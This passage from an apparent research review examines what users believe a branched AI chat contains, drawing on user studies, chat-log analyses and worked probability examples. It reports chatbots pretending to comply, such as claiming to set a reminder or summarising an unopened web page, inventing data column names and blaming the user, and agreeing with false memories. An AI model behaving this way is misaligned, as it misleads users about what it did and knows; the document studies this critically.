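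Barry and Hines came closer to asking about context. Their prototype lets a user correct an earlier mistake by having the model rewrite the conversation, which removes the mistake from the history. In one task, participants asked about Ireland's economic output in 2021, then corrected the country to Iceland, and then the year to 2022. They did this once in an ordinary chat, where the old questions and answers stayed in the context, and once with rewriting. After each version, they rated how easy it was to understand which assumptions or constraints were in effect.

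With rewriting, participants rated the constraints as easier to understand and were more confident that the chatbot would follow the updated ones. But they never had to say what the constraints were, so the study cannot show whether those who found them easy to understand had them right. The result is also somewhat less certain than reported, because the analysis treats each person's answers on three tasks as independent. Some comments suggest that gaps in understanding remained even with rewriting, since participants asked for clearer reminders of the active constraints and for ways to compare the conversation before and after a change.

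### How common the uncertainty is

The CanvasConvo study cannot show what share of users misunderstand branches. The researchers interviewed participants about broad topics such as workflows, navigation and exploration through branching, then looked for patterns in what they said. They did not test all 24 participants on what a branch contained. A participant who said nothing about context may have understood it, never thought about it, or been confidently wrong. "Several" therefore counts only the participants who mentioned a problem.

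Even a proper test with 24 people would give only a rough estimate of how often users are wrong about what a branch has received. If one of the 24 answered incorrectly, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%. The problem could be negligible, or it could affect about a fifth of users.

The researchers note that their results may not apply to novices. Novices won't necessarily do worse, since P23's case shows that expertise doesn't guarantee a correct understanding, and novices who use branches only for simple tasks may less often need to know what a branch has inherited. Participants also chose their own work, which varied a lot in length and complexity. What a branch had inherited may hardly have mattered to someone who opened it, asked one question and left.

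Five days is also a short time, so some of the uncertainty may have come from using a new system and might have faded with practice. But practice could have strengthened wrong beliefs, because users have little reason to question their beliefs about a branch that usually gives good answers.

A single clear case is still useful to a designer. It shows that a user can watch a tutorial, use software that works correctly, have a map of the conversation available, know a great deal about AI, and still not know what a branch contains. One case can't show how many users will have this problem, but it is a good reason for designers to test their own interfaces.

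### What other studies of branching measured

*VisCanvas* (2026) compares a branching canvas for making charts with AI to a chat version with the same main functions. Twenty computer science graduate students at Arizona State University used both, with up to 20 minutes of free exploration in each. They found the two about equally easy and equally demanding, but the canvas scored significantly higher on support for pursuing several directions at once. For open-ended work, 14 of the 20 leaned toward the canvas. For making a specific chart, 10 preferred chat and 8 the canvas.

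One participant praised the VisCanvas interface because "I can clearly see what I prompted and what the LLM generated." That comment describes the screen, which differs considerably from what the model receives. VisCanvas sends the model no chat history. When a user asks for a new chart, the system sends the request, a summary of the data and the specifications of any charts that feed into the new one. When the user asks for suggestions, it instead collects the analysis goals stored along the path from the first box. If the user had explained two boxes earlier why they distrusted one column of the data, and no chart reflected this, the explanation would still be visible on the canvas but would not reach the model with the next chart request. A study of what users believe the model knows would be especially informative here, because the context it receives depends on the command they choose.

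*ChatGraPhT* (2025) describes a prototype that lets users merge branches as well as split them, so a message can have more than one history leading to it. Its designers evaluated it by using it themselves, and they acknowledge that this cannot show how outsiders might misinterpret it. Designers are less able than other users to find such misunderstandings this way, because they already know the system's rules.

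*Evaluating Node-tree Interfaces for AI Explainability* (2025) had separate groups of people do business tasks with either a node-tree interface or an ordinary chatbot, and measured how much they trusted it. These measurements don't show whether trust in a branch was calibrated, because that also requires knowing which answers lacked relevant information and whether people trusted those answers less.

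*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that in the ContextBranch experiment, branching raised response quality by 2.5% and shrank the context by 58.1% across 30 software engineering scenarios. These figures measure the model's replies and the text it received, not users' beliefs. Leaving out more than half of the context can help the model but give the user more to keep track of.

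### Reports from user forums

Forum posts show the confusion in everyday use, but they can't show how widespread it is because they come from people who had a complaint or an idea to share. The clearest example is aliexe, who believed that ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" carried over the full conversation, contrary to journalists' reports. If the journalists were right and aliexe had branched from the middle of a chat, this belief was a false inclusion, even though aliexe had thought about the feature enough to propose alternatives.

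*Making LLM conversation structure visible for heavily revised workflows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, argues that marking where a conversation diverges "changes user understanding" and prepares people better for their next prompt. This is a developer's untested impression of their own tool, NavGPT, a browser extension that displays the structure of a chat. CanvasConvo also marked its branch points, but participant P23 still did not know what a branch had inherited.

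## Where wrong beliefs about context come from

No study has traced a user's wrong belief about a branch to its cause. The most likely causes are beliefs carried over from ordinary chats, replies that don't show when information is missing, memory features that have changed what assistants can do, and misleading cues on the screen. Nearly all the evidence comes from chats without branches, so applying it to branches is mostly inference.

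### Beliefs carried over from ordinary chat

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought an assistant's memory worked. Many were students, and most had used several assistants, such as ChatGPT and Kimi. The interviews centered on ChatGPT's memory feature and did not cover branches. The researchers sorted the answers into four mental models but did not count how many people held each.

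A "substantial group" thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation, or, as one participant put it, "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". In a branched chat, the effect of this belief would depend on how the user creates the branch. ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" opens a new conversation, so this user would expect the branch to start empty, which is a false exclusion of the whole shared history. Editing a message keeps the user in the same window, so a cook with this belief who rewrites the message about the nut allergy would assume that the assistant still knows about the allergy, which is a false inclusion.

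Other participants thought the company adds their chats to the model's training data. This belief has some basis, since Lin notes that companies may reuse logs to train future models, but such training would not change the model during a conversation. Someone who thinks the model has permanently learned about the allergy would expect every branch to take it into account, even one that splits off before the message that mentions it.

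A third group described memory as an active process. One participant, a software engineer by training, imagined the assistant analyzing what the user said, extracting the important points and storing them separately. Account memory works much like this, but a branch that copies messages includes or omits each one based on its position in the conversation, regardless of its importance.

One participant in the same group thought the assistant adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, "the stacking of text content". This is wrong about ChatGPT's memory feature, but it describes quite well how a product builds the context within one conversation. Someone who thinks this way could often predict what a branch has received by checking which messages are above the new one.

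The remaining answers amounted to "I don't know". One came from an AI researcher who had never used the memory feature so, as in the CanvasConvo study, expertise did not guarantee understanding.

Some participants opened a new chat to reset an assistant that was stuck on a flawed instruction. One complained that the assistant kept revising their code to fit their first requirement, so they had to "start a completely new environment". An empty chat removes the old requirement, unless account memory brings it back, but a branch from the latest message keeps it as part of the shared history. To remove it, the user would have to branch from a message before the one that states it. ChatGPT displays the copied messages at the top of the new chat, which should warn some people, but a user who has always reset the assistant by opening a new chat may not consider what those messages do.

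The researchers treat the belief that memory ends with the conversation as a misconception, but they do not report checking it against each participant's products and settings. The belief was correct for anyone whose assistant had no memory feature or had it turned off. Some participants who held it may have understood their own assistant well, and would be wrong only after switching to one that remembers past conversations.

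### Expectations visible in chat logs

Unlike interviews about memory, chat logs record what people type when they want something done. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot's setup is public, so the researchers knew it could not fulfil requests that depended on opening web pages, running code, making images or remembering earlier sessions.

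The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. One language model flagged possible misconceptions, a second rechecked the flags, and a third applied the final definitions. At least one researcher then reviewed each candidate. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754 candidates and found at least one of eight kinds of misconception in 450. In an earlier trial on 30 conversations, three researchers' labels matched fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.62 before discussion and 0.72 after they clarified a rule.

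The most common misconception, found in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could read web pages. Mistakes about context were much rarer. In eight conversations (about one in 1,400 of those screened), the user assumed the chatbot remembered an earlier session. In five (about one in 2,300), the user tried to clear the session by typing a command. The researchers call these counts lower bounds, because the models may have missed some cases.

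They also caution that a prompt is imperfect evidence of what a user believes, since people sometimes ask for the impossible to see what happens. One of the eight users asked "do you remember our last convo?", accepted that the chatbot could not, and moved on to a new task. This user seems to have been checking whether the chatbot could remember, rather than assuming that it could.

In another conversation, a user wanted to finish "code that you and i were working on earlier" and pasted in the script, but objected when the chatbot described it in general terms. The user expected the chatbot to know that they had been working together in Google Colab, an online programming tool, on someone else's code. The user realized that the script might need pasting again but assumed that the circumstances around it had carried over. A person who copies a result from one branch to another could easily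 make the same mistake.

The study could detect these beliefs only when users referred to the missing conversation, so the small counts don't show that such beliefs are rare. Confident mistakes are as easy to miss in logs as in interviews. In the dinner plan, a cook who wrongly thinks the dessert branch has the new guest count would type "suggest a dessert", and nobody reading the log would notice the mistake.

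Most of the five people who tried to clear the session typed only "clear". In a terminal, the text window where programmers enter commands, that word empties the screen. The WildChat chatbot treated it as an ordinary message, and the earlier messages stayed in the context. All five users carried on, typically with a new task. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they either noticed that the command had failed or believed it had wiped the chatbot's memory, although the old messages were still on the screen. Believing that the memory had been wiped would be a false exclusion, because the old task was still in the context and could influence the answers to the new one.

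### Replies that hide the gap

When one of these users typed "clear" after a debugging session, the chatbot answered "Understood!" and offered further help. It did not explain in any of the five conversations that the command did not exist.

O'Brien and colleagues describe five ways in which the chatbot responded to requests it could not properly carry out:

- It refused, for example by explaining that it could not browse the internet.
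- It answered with a qualification, such as the date its training data ended.
- It did a different task, for instance writing a Python program when the user wanted the result of a calculation.
- It pretended to comply. It told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call, and gave another the "key points" of a web page that in fact described a different method.
- It attempted the task without mentioning any limitation.

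Explicit refusals appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 31%. The researchers counted them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses subtler admissions. The rate was 63% when users expected an image or other non-text output and 25% when they expected web access, probably because a text-only chatbot has trouble faking a picture but can easily write a plausible summary of a page it never opened. Some of the difference, however, comes from how the researchers defined a misconception. They excluded requests for a chart if the user seemed happy to receive code instead, which raised the share of refusals among the conversations they counted.

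Some replies pointed the user toward the wrong cause of a problem. One user asked for a program to analyze a weather dataset and gave only a link to it. The chatbot invented column names, and the program crashed. The chatbot then advised the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns, without saying that it had guessed them.

The chatbot's replies about earlier sessions also varied. It told one user that each interaction was "stateless", meaning that it retained nothing between them. When another user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, it asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" That user could reasonably have concluded that the chatbot still had the earlier conversation.

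In a branch, a model may be unable to tell that something is missing. The WildChat requests often contained a clue, such as a link the chatbot could not open or a mention of a conversation it had no record of. But in the dessert example, the context states that there are six guests, and nothing in it or the request suggests that the user later changed the number in another branch, so even an honest model would plan for six. It could notice the gap only if the user referred to the change, for instance by writing "use the new guest count".

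Models have also had trouble noticing missing text, even when that was their only task. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested them on identifying text removed from a document, and they performed poorly. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially. Current models may do better, but a branch that copies messages usually contains no placeholder for what happened elsewhere.

### Whether visible failure corrects a belief

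O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether people repeated the same mistake. They identified users by scrambled internet address, which is imprecise because several people can share an address and one person can have several. Of the 144 addresses with a request that assumed web access, 26 (18%) had such requests in more than one conversation. The figure was 10% for running code and 9% for calculations. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output all came from different addresses.

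The researchers suggest that visible failure corrects the belief. A user who asks for a picture and gets none learns that the chatbot can't make one, but a user who gets a plausible, made-up summary of a web page sees no sign of failure. A less encouraging explanation they offer is that people who didn't get their picture may have stopped using the chatbot, while those who got a convincing fake had more reason to come back. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart using the logs.

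A simpler possibility is that programmers need help with web pages more often than they need pictures. The researchers adjusted for how many conversations each address contributed, but not for how often its users wanted each kind of help. The observed rate of asking twice was zero out of 62, but the true rate could be as high as about 6% by the method the researchers used for their error bars.

If visible failure does correct beliefs, false inclusions in branches should be hard to correct, because a dessert for six looks like any other recipe. Even when eight people sit down to eat, the cook might blame their own planning. A false exclusion is more likely to be noticed, because the assistant may mention the information the user thought it lacked. A cook who believes the dessert branch is empty will discover the mistake if the recipe begins "since one guest is allergic to nuts", but not if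 the assistant leaves out the almonds without saying why. Nobody has yet tested this difference in branched chats.

### Whether current models admit missing context

The WildChat replies came from models that are several generations old. Anthropic has since begun testing for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model invents content it never received or claims to have tools it lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing, describes these tests under *Honesty & Hallucinations*. One set of 500 prompts referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. Another 500 asked for tasks that required unavailable tools, such as reading a file or querying a database.

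Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, again included a test for "missing-context hallucinations". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that the model was less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs". This should help a user who asks about a file they forgot to attach. The result is less informative about branches, where the user often doesn't mention the missing information.

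In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Those cases did not specifically involve missing context, but they are a reason not to treat a confident tone as evidence that the model has all the relevant facts.

In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, two models responded differently to a user who was upset at losing the feel of a fantasy story they had built with an assistant. Claude Fable 5 answered that it had no memory of past conversations and could not recall the story. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 offered to "find that voice again" and asked how the user wanted it to sound, without mentioning that it might not have the story. That reply could easily leave a user believing that the old story was still available, although one pair of replies cannot show how either model usually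 behaves.

Summaries create a different problem, because a model can give a confident wrong answer based on the little information they keep. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) led models into a mistake, gave them a short note about it to carry forward, and then pointed out where the mistake was without giving the right answer. In one example, seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 cost $46, but a false claim that the pens cost $27 in total led the model to answer $55. If the note kept the $55 but dropped the prices, the model could not work out the correct total.

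Four of the eight models tested repeated the wrong answer when given such a note, but declined to answer without one. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases. But when Kwon required them to fill in an answer field, with no option to decline, they gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time with the note and never without it. Whether a model admits that it lacks information can therefore depend on the product it runs in as well as on the model.

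Kwon's tests did not involve branches, but a branch that starts from a summary could fail in the same way. The summary might keep "buy two tarts" but omit the guest count used to choose that number. If the cook then says the guest count was wrong, the assistant may repeat "two tarts" when it should ask how many people are coming.

### Old misconceptions that memory has made true

A WildChat user in 2023 who expected the chatbot to remember last week's conversation was wrong. The same expectation can now be right in ChatGPT or Claude if account memory is on and the product retrieves the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several of the misconceptions they counted would not apply to a current assistant.

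The opposite belief, that nothing passes between conversations, was right for the WildChat chatbot but is wrong for a product with account memory. Users may have learned it from an assistant. Anyone who read in 2023 that every interaction was "stateless" received a correction that was accurate then but is now out of date. Claude Fable 5's reply in CAREBench that it starts fresh each time could mislead users in the same way. It was presumably correct in the test, but it would be wrong in the Claude app with memory turned on.

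The change doesn't make it safe to believe "it remembers everything" either. Account memory keeps only a selection, and what it keeps may not resemble anything the user typed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories ChatGPT stores, cites an entry recording that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and financial constraints. The user may have mentioned those circumstances without expecting the product to turn them into a general description. If that description reaches a new branch, the user is unlikely to guess it is there.

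Even people who know about account memory can't easily tell when it has influenced an answer. One participant in the memory interviews complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memories it has used, and wondered whether it used them all. Another reported that old questions about combustion, their research field, resurfaced in answers about unrelated coursework. ChatGPT's source list only partly solves the problem because it may be incomplete.

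Users can't reliably check what an assistant remembers by asking it, because it may agree with whatever the question implies. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions that contained plausible but false memories about a user. They scored the replies from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the model always resisted the false memory. Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26. With a memory system added, GPT-4o-mini scored between 22 and 27 and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 14 and 17, depending on which of four systems was used.

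Both models are well behind today's, and the memory systems were not the ones built into ChatGPT or Claude. Still, the result is a reason to avoid leading questions. "You remember that we're eight now, right?" encourages the assistant to say yes and puts the new number into the context. "How many guests are coming?" is a better test because the assistant has to produce the number.

Account memory adds exceptions to a fairly simple rule about branches. A user could learn that ChatGPT copies everything up to the branch point and nothing after it, confirm this several times with memory off, and then be wrong when they turn memory on. Or, if memory happens to bring the new guest count into the dessert branch, the cook could conclude from that one answer that branches share everything and stop repeating changes that memory does not pick up.

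### Cues on the screen

In a short chat without branches, the messages on the screen closely match what the model receives, apart from the product's hidden instructions and anything drawn from memory. People therefore learn from experience to treat the transcript as the context, which rarely causes trouble in a simple chat.

Branching can make what users see differ from what the model receives in both directions. Users may assume the model has a neighboring branch because it is visible on the canvas, even though it is missing from the context (a false inclusion). They may also assume that the old version of an edited message is gone because it is hidden, when it is still sent to the model from a flat log (a false exclusion). Compaction widens the mismatch. The users who typed "clear" are the closest thing to direct evidence here, but their behavior is ambiguous. If they believed the command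 had worked, they must have thought of the chatbot's memory as separate from the transcript, which is correct even though the command did nothing.

An interface can also lead users to picture a branch as a copy of the original chat, a live link to it or a fresh start. ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" suggests a copy because it repeats the earlier messages at the top, but it also suggests a fresh start because "new chat" has long meant an empty one. On a canvas, the lines joining the boxes could suggest a live link that carries later changes.

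Suppose the dessert branch receives the history up to the branch point and nothing from memory. Its context then includes the nut allergy, but not the change to eight guests or anything the user later adds to the original branch, such as a new date for the dinner. The table shows which mistakes each belief about the branch's context would produce.

| How the user pictures the branch | Nut allergy (before the branch point) | Eight guests (after the branch point) | New date (added to the original later) |
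|---|---|---|---|
| Copy up to the chosen message | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Copy of the whole chat | Correct | False inclusion | Correct |
| Live link to the original chat | Correct | False inclusion | False inclusion |
| Fresh start | False exclusion | Correct | Correct |

A user with the wrong idea of what a branch knows can still be right about most individual facts. A cook who thinks the branch is a fresh start is wrong only about the allergy, and right about the guest count and the date. A few correct predictions don't show that a user understands the inheritance rule, and they may make the user more confident in the wrong idea. What a branch knows also depends on the product. If account memory carries the new date across, a user who imagines a live link is right about the date, but for the wrong reason.

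These pictures come from working through the possible inheritance rules, not from interviews. The closest evidence from branched chats is that CanvasConvo's participants saw branches as independent spaces, which is consistent with believing either that a branch copies the earlier conversation or that it starts fresh. No study has tested how changing a branch's wording or layout affects what users believe it contains.

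### Expectations borrowed from people and other software

Chat assistants write in the first person and keep the same name in every branch, so users may naturally expect them to remember as a person would. Some participants in the memory interviews wanted this. One wanted an assistant that felt like "someone who knows you", and another wanted it to remember what they had confided. A third wanted to keep recent memory separate from long-term memory, a distinction people often make about their own memory. Lin cites studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed how users judged an assistant's accuracy and risks, and surveys in which the public saw AI as increasingly human-like.

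Human memory is a poor model for a branch. A friend who hears something in the kitchen still knows it in the living room, and people tend to remember what they heard five minutes ago better than a remark from last week. But a branch may include last week's message word for word, because that message is part of the shared history, and lack what the user typed five minutes ago in another branch. Someone who expects a branch to work like human memory is therefore likely to make false inclusions, particularly about recent messages.

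People who use AI companions may hold such expectations more strongly. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them about specific occasions when a companion had remembered or forgotten something. Some described long attachments to one character across several platforms or formats. The character stayed the same when they moved, but there was no reason to expect its stored conversations to move too. Someone can be fond of a character and still know that each app keeps separate records, so attachment does not prove a false belief about memory.

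Programmers can also draw on what they know of branches in version control software such as Git, which records successive versions of a project. A Git branch starts from a saved version, and later changes stay separate until someone merges them. Programmers who expect a chat branch to start the same way will be right if the chat copies the history up to the branch point. In Claude Code, however, they may wrongly expect each branch to have its own project files as well.

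O'Brien and colleagues noticed a related habit in an early sample of the WildChat logs. When the chatbot supplied only the changed lines of a program, some users asked for the "full code" with the change included. These users may have thought that the chatbot stored exact versions, as version control does, or they may have trusted it to reproduce the rest accurately. The researchers could not tell which from the logs, so they did not count these requests as misconceptions. The chatbot had the earlier version only as text in its context, so it had to write the program out again. In a branch that starts from a summary, the exact code may not be in the context.

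Email is a third comparison. A forwarded email includes any earlier messages quoted in it but not the replies that other people send later, much as a branch copies the history only up to the branch point. Nobody appears to have tested whether people apply what they know about email to branched chats. The comparison would help them understand the basic rule, but it would not hold for chats that use memory or compaction, because an email program does not add facts from other threads or replace the quoted messages with a summary.

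## When a wrong belief about context misplaces trust

A user can be wrong about what a branch received and still make a good decision. The missing fact may not affect their question, or the answer may happen to suit them. The mistake does harm only if the information matters to the answer, the user accepts or rejects the answer because of the mistake, and nobody catches it in time. The table shows the likely result of each combination of belief and fact.

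| What the user believes | The branch has the information | The branch lacks the information |
|---|---|---|
| The branch has it | Correct belief: the user can safely leave it out of the prompt | False inclusion: the user doesn't restate it and accepts an answer that ignores it |
| The branch lacks it | False exclusion: the user takes an influenced answer for a fresh one, overlooks private material, or rejects a sound answer | Correct belief: the user supplies it, or gets the fresh answer they wanted |
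| The user is unsure | The user restates it, checks the answer or abandons the branch needlessly | Restating it fills the gap |

Most of these consequences are inferences from how branches work. The exception comes from *Conversations in Space* (2026), which reports that uncertainty sometimes lowered users' confidence in its system, CanvasConvo.

### When the branch lacks something the user thinks it has

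Suppose someone planning a holiday mentions a bad knee in one branch, then asks for a day's walk in another branch that doesn't include that message. They think the assistant knows about the knee, so they don't mention it again, even though repeating it would have fixed the problem. When the assistant suggests a walk, they assume it chose one suitable for a bad knee.

In a hypothetical case, 95% of the walks the assistant suggests are suitable if it knows about the knee, and 70% are if it doesn't. A user who wrongly thinks it knows will overestimate the chance that a suggested walk is suitable by 25 percentage points. Their trust is misplaced even when the walk turns out fine, which will happen 70% of the time, and each good walk makes their belief look correct.

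Some broken constraints are easy to spot. A hotel at $300 a night exceeds a budget of $150, so the user will probably notice the problem regardless of what they believe about the context. But a description of a walk may not mention a steep descent, so the user has to rely on what they think the assistant took into account.

### When the branch has something the user thinks it lacks

People sometimes keep information from an assistant on purpose. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participant P11 withheld the task requirements because they might "influence how it interprets the query." Withholding them works in an empty chat. But if P11 left them out of a prompt in a branch whose shared history includes them, the model would still receive them, and P11 would wrongly believe they hadn't influenced the reply.

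Others start a new chat to get an unbiased answer. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 people who regularly used chat assistants to look things up. One, P2, liked to open a new chat so that the assistant "would think from a fresh perspective". P2 also spoke of the assistant "looking up all the other chats", but it is unclear from the published quotation whether P2 thought a new chat would prevent this. If the assistant did consult the other chats, its answer would not be independent of them.

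A user who wrongly thinks a branch starts empty may also reveal private information. For example, they might discuss a medical diagnosis with an assistant, then branch from a later message to draft a letter to their employer. The assistant may include the diagnosis as a helpful explanation, and the user may not think to look for it. Checking the letter's facts would not reveal the problem, because they can all be accurate. The user might also let a colleague read the branch without scrolling up to see which messages it copied.

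A false exclusion can lead a user to reject a sound answer, such as a correct budget. The wasted work does less harm than an injured knee, but the user will probably never find out that the answer was right.

### When the user isn't sure

Doubting whether a branch has one or two important constraints is useful, because restating them takes only a sentence and prevents a mistake if the branch lacks them.

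Not knowing what carried over into a branch is a bigger problem when the user has a lot to restate. A person who has made twenty decisions about a house renovation opens a branch largely to avoid explaining them again. If they can't tell which decisions carried over, they have to repeat all twenty, check each answer against a list, or give up on branching and copy text between separate chats. Repeating and checking take up the time the branch was supposed to save, and they may leave something out when copying.

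### What a second opinion is worth

A user may test an answer by asking the same question again in a branch. A matching reply should reassure them less if the shared history contains the first reply.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether their lease allows subletting, and the assistant gets yes-or-no questions like this right 80% of the time. The tenant asks twice and checks whether the answers agree. If the two answers are independent, then over 100 such questions both are right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). Of the 68 questions where the answers agree, they are right on 64, or 94%.

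Now suppose the second answer comes from a branch that includes the first, and repeats it on half the questions. On those 50, the answers always agree, and they are right on 40 and wrong on 10. On the other 50, the answers are still independent, so both are right on 32 and both are wrong on 2. The answers now agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of them, which is 86%. If the second answer always repeats the first, agreement adds no information and the figure stays at 80%.

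| How often the second answer repeats the first | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (independent) | 64 | 4 | 68 | 94% |
| Half the time | 72 | 12 | 84 | 86% |
| Always | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

In general, if each answer is right with probability *p* and the second repeats the first with probability *r*, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

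[*rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*²] ÷ [*r* + (1 − *r*)(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)].

A tenant who wrongly thinks the branch is fresh will be 94% sure of a matching answer when they should be 86% sure. Because the branch isn't fresh, three times as many wrong answers pass the test, 12 in 100 instead of 4. The tenant also gets matching answers more often, which makes the test seem more reliable even though it is less reliable.

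The numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have measured how often a model repeats itself in a branch, but there is some evidence that it happens. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* cites work by Laban and colleagues, who simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that the models relied too much on their own earlier replies. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do this less.

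Even two separate chats with the same model are not fully independent, because the model has the same training in both and will tend to make the same mistakes. The 94% is therefore a best case. For questions with many possible answers, a match between two independent replies would be stronger evidence than it is here, since two wrong answers would seldom coincide. The match would therefore lose more of its value if one reply simply repeated the other.

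However, an empty chat isn't always better, because it also lacks the facts. Suppose the assistant is right only 60% of the time without the lease. The first answer and the fresh one are then both right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8, so when they agree, they are right 48 times out of 56, which is again 86%. The tenant has removed the first answer's influence, but agreement gives them no more certainty than it would with a branch that repeats itself half the time.

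The tenant gets the best second opinion from a branch that includes the lease but not the assistant's first answer. They can branch from a message before that answer, or regenerate it if the product leaves the old reply out of the context. They also need to check that the branch doesn't include their own view of the lease.

Checks outside the chat can have the same weakness. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser to look things up and make plans. When participants checked its answers, they often turned to the sources Copilot had used. Finding the claim there confirms that Copilot reported the source correctly, but is weaker evidence that the source is right.

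### The average cost of extra context

The ContextBranch experiment gives a rough idea of how much irrelevant shared history harms an answer. Its 30 scenarios covered ten kinds of software problem, such as slow database queries, with three versions of each. In each scenario, a developer explained a problem over five or six exchanges, went off on three unrelated tangents, and then asked a final question about the original problem. When the conversation was linear, the model received all the messages, 31 on average. When the tangents were on separate branches, it received only 13. The experiment's design produced this reduction, so it isn't evidence of how people use branches.

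GPT-4 wrote both answers, and a separate session of the same model scored them from 1 to 10 without being told which was which. The average score rose 2.5%, from 8.46 to 8.67. Most of the gain was in focus, which rose from 8.70 to 9.10, and in the use of relevant earlier discussion, which rose from 7.37 to 7.87. Accuracy hardly changed, from 9.03 to 9.07.

A user who wrongly thinks a branch has left old tangents behind is not much worse off. The answer they get is about a fifth of a point worse on a ten-point scale and almost exactly as accurate. A designer deciding which false belief to tackle first could reasonably give this one low priority.

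Branching improved the score in 20 scenarios, made no difference in nine and lowered it slightly in one. The largest gain was a full point, in two scenarios. One of these was about tidying up 600 lines of tangled code. With the tangents in its context, the model brought up database migration and real-time notifications, which had nothing to do with the question. The scenarios without a gain typically had a simple final question, tangents so remote that the model ignored them, or a final question that repeated all the necessary facts. Restating the necessary facts in the final question may therefore protect users against irrelevant context as well as missing context.

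The experiment is a poor guide to more serious kinds of false exclusion. Its extra context was designed to distract the model, whereas the model's own first answer or a user's complaint about a colleague would push it toward a particular conclusion. An answer that repeats an earlier mistake can still be focused, specific and relevant, so the judge might not mark it down. The accuracy scores were also already so high that they had little room to rise, and a model grading answers like its own may miss the errors it tends to make.

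The 2.5% figure also doesn't measure the harm from false inclusion, because both versions of each scenario contained every fact needed for the final question. The loss could have been much larger if the branch had lacked the developer's main constraint.

### Whether accurate mental models improve decisions

Nobody has yet measured the whole sequence in branched conversations, from what a user believes about the context, to how much they trust the answer, to whether they were right to act on it. The best evidence that such beliefs affect decisions comes from three older experiments with much simpler AI systems.

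In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the "error boundary", the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on a production line were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by working out when Marvin failed.

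Workers did improve with practice. One had a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. This worker first learned to override it on small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and realized about halfway through the game that color didn't matter. Across the experiment, with 25 workers hired for each condition, people earned more when a simple rule described Marvin's errors than when a complicated one did. They generally earned less when each object had more features to consider.

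The payoffs also show when a false belief leads to the wrong decision. Accepting Marvin's answer gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, so accepting pays off on average only if the answer is right more than 80% of the time. With the same payoffs in the example of the walk for a bad knee, accepting the assistant's suggestion gains 3 cents on average if it knows about the knee and is right 95% of the time. If it doesn't know and is right 70% of the time, accepting loses 2 cents on average. A user who wrongly thinks the assistant knows about the knee will accept a suggestion they should check.

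If the suggestion were right 85% of the time even without knowledge of the knee, accepting it would be the better choice either way, and the false belief would not matter. The belief would also not matter if a mistake were so harmful that the user should check even a 95% reliable answer. A false belief about context changes the best decision only when the break-even point lies between the answer's reliability with the information and its reliability without it.

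Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin followed its error rule. When it failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%, with little improvement over time. The researchers note that errors can look this erratic when the AI uses features that the person can't see. Branching can create the same difficulty. A user might ask similar questions in two branches and get a good answer in one and a bad answer in the other because of a difference in context that the screen doesn't show. The user may then conclude that the assistant is unreliable, even though it failed for a consistent reason.

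This experiment is good evidence that people make better decisions when they can learn where an AI fails. It is less direct evidence about beliefs, because the researchers changed Marvin's errors and inferred the workers' mental models from their choices. The workers also found out after every round whether they had been right, while someone choosing a walk finds out hours later, if at all. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is.

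Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, asked people what they believed about an AI, including what it remembered. In their game, an AI called WordBot gave one-word hints and the player tried to guess the target word. WordBot did not remember previous rounds, and it rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess. The researchers first listened to 11 people think aloud as they played, then had 89 people play online and fill in a survey.

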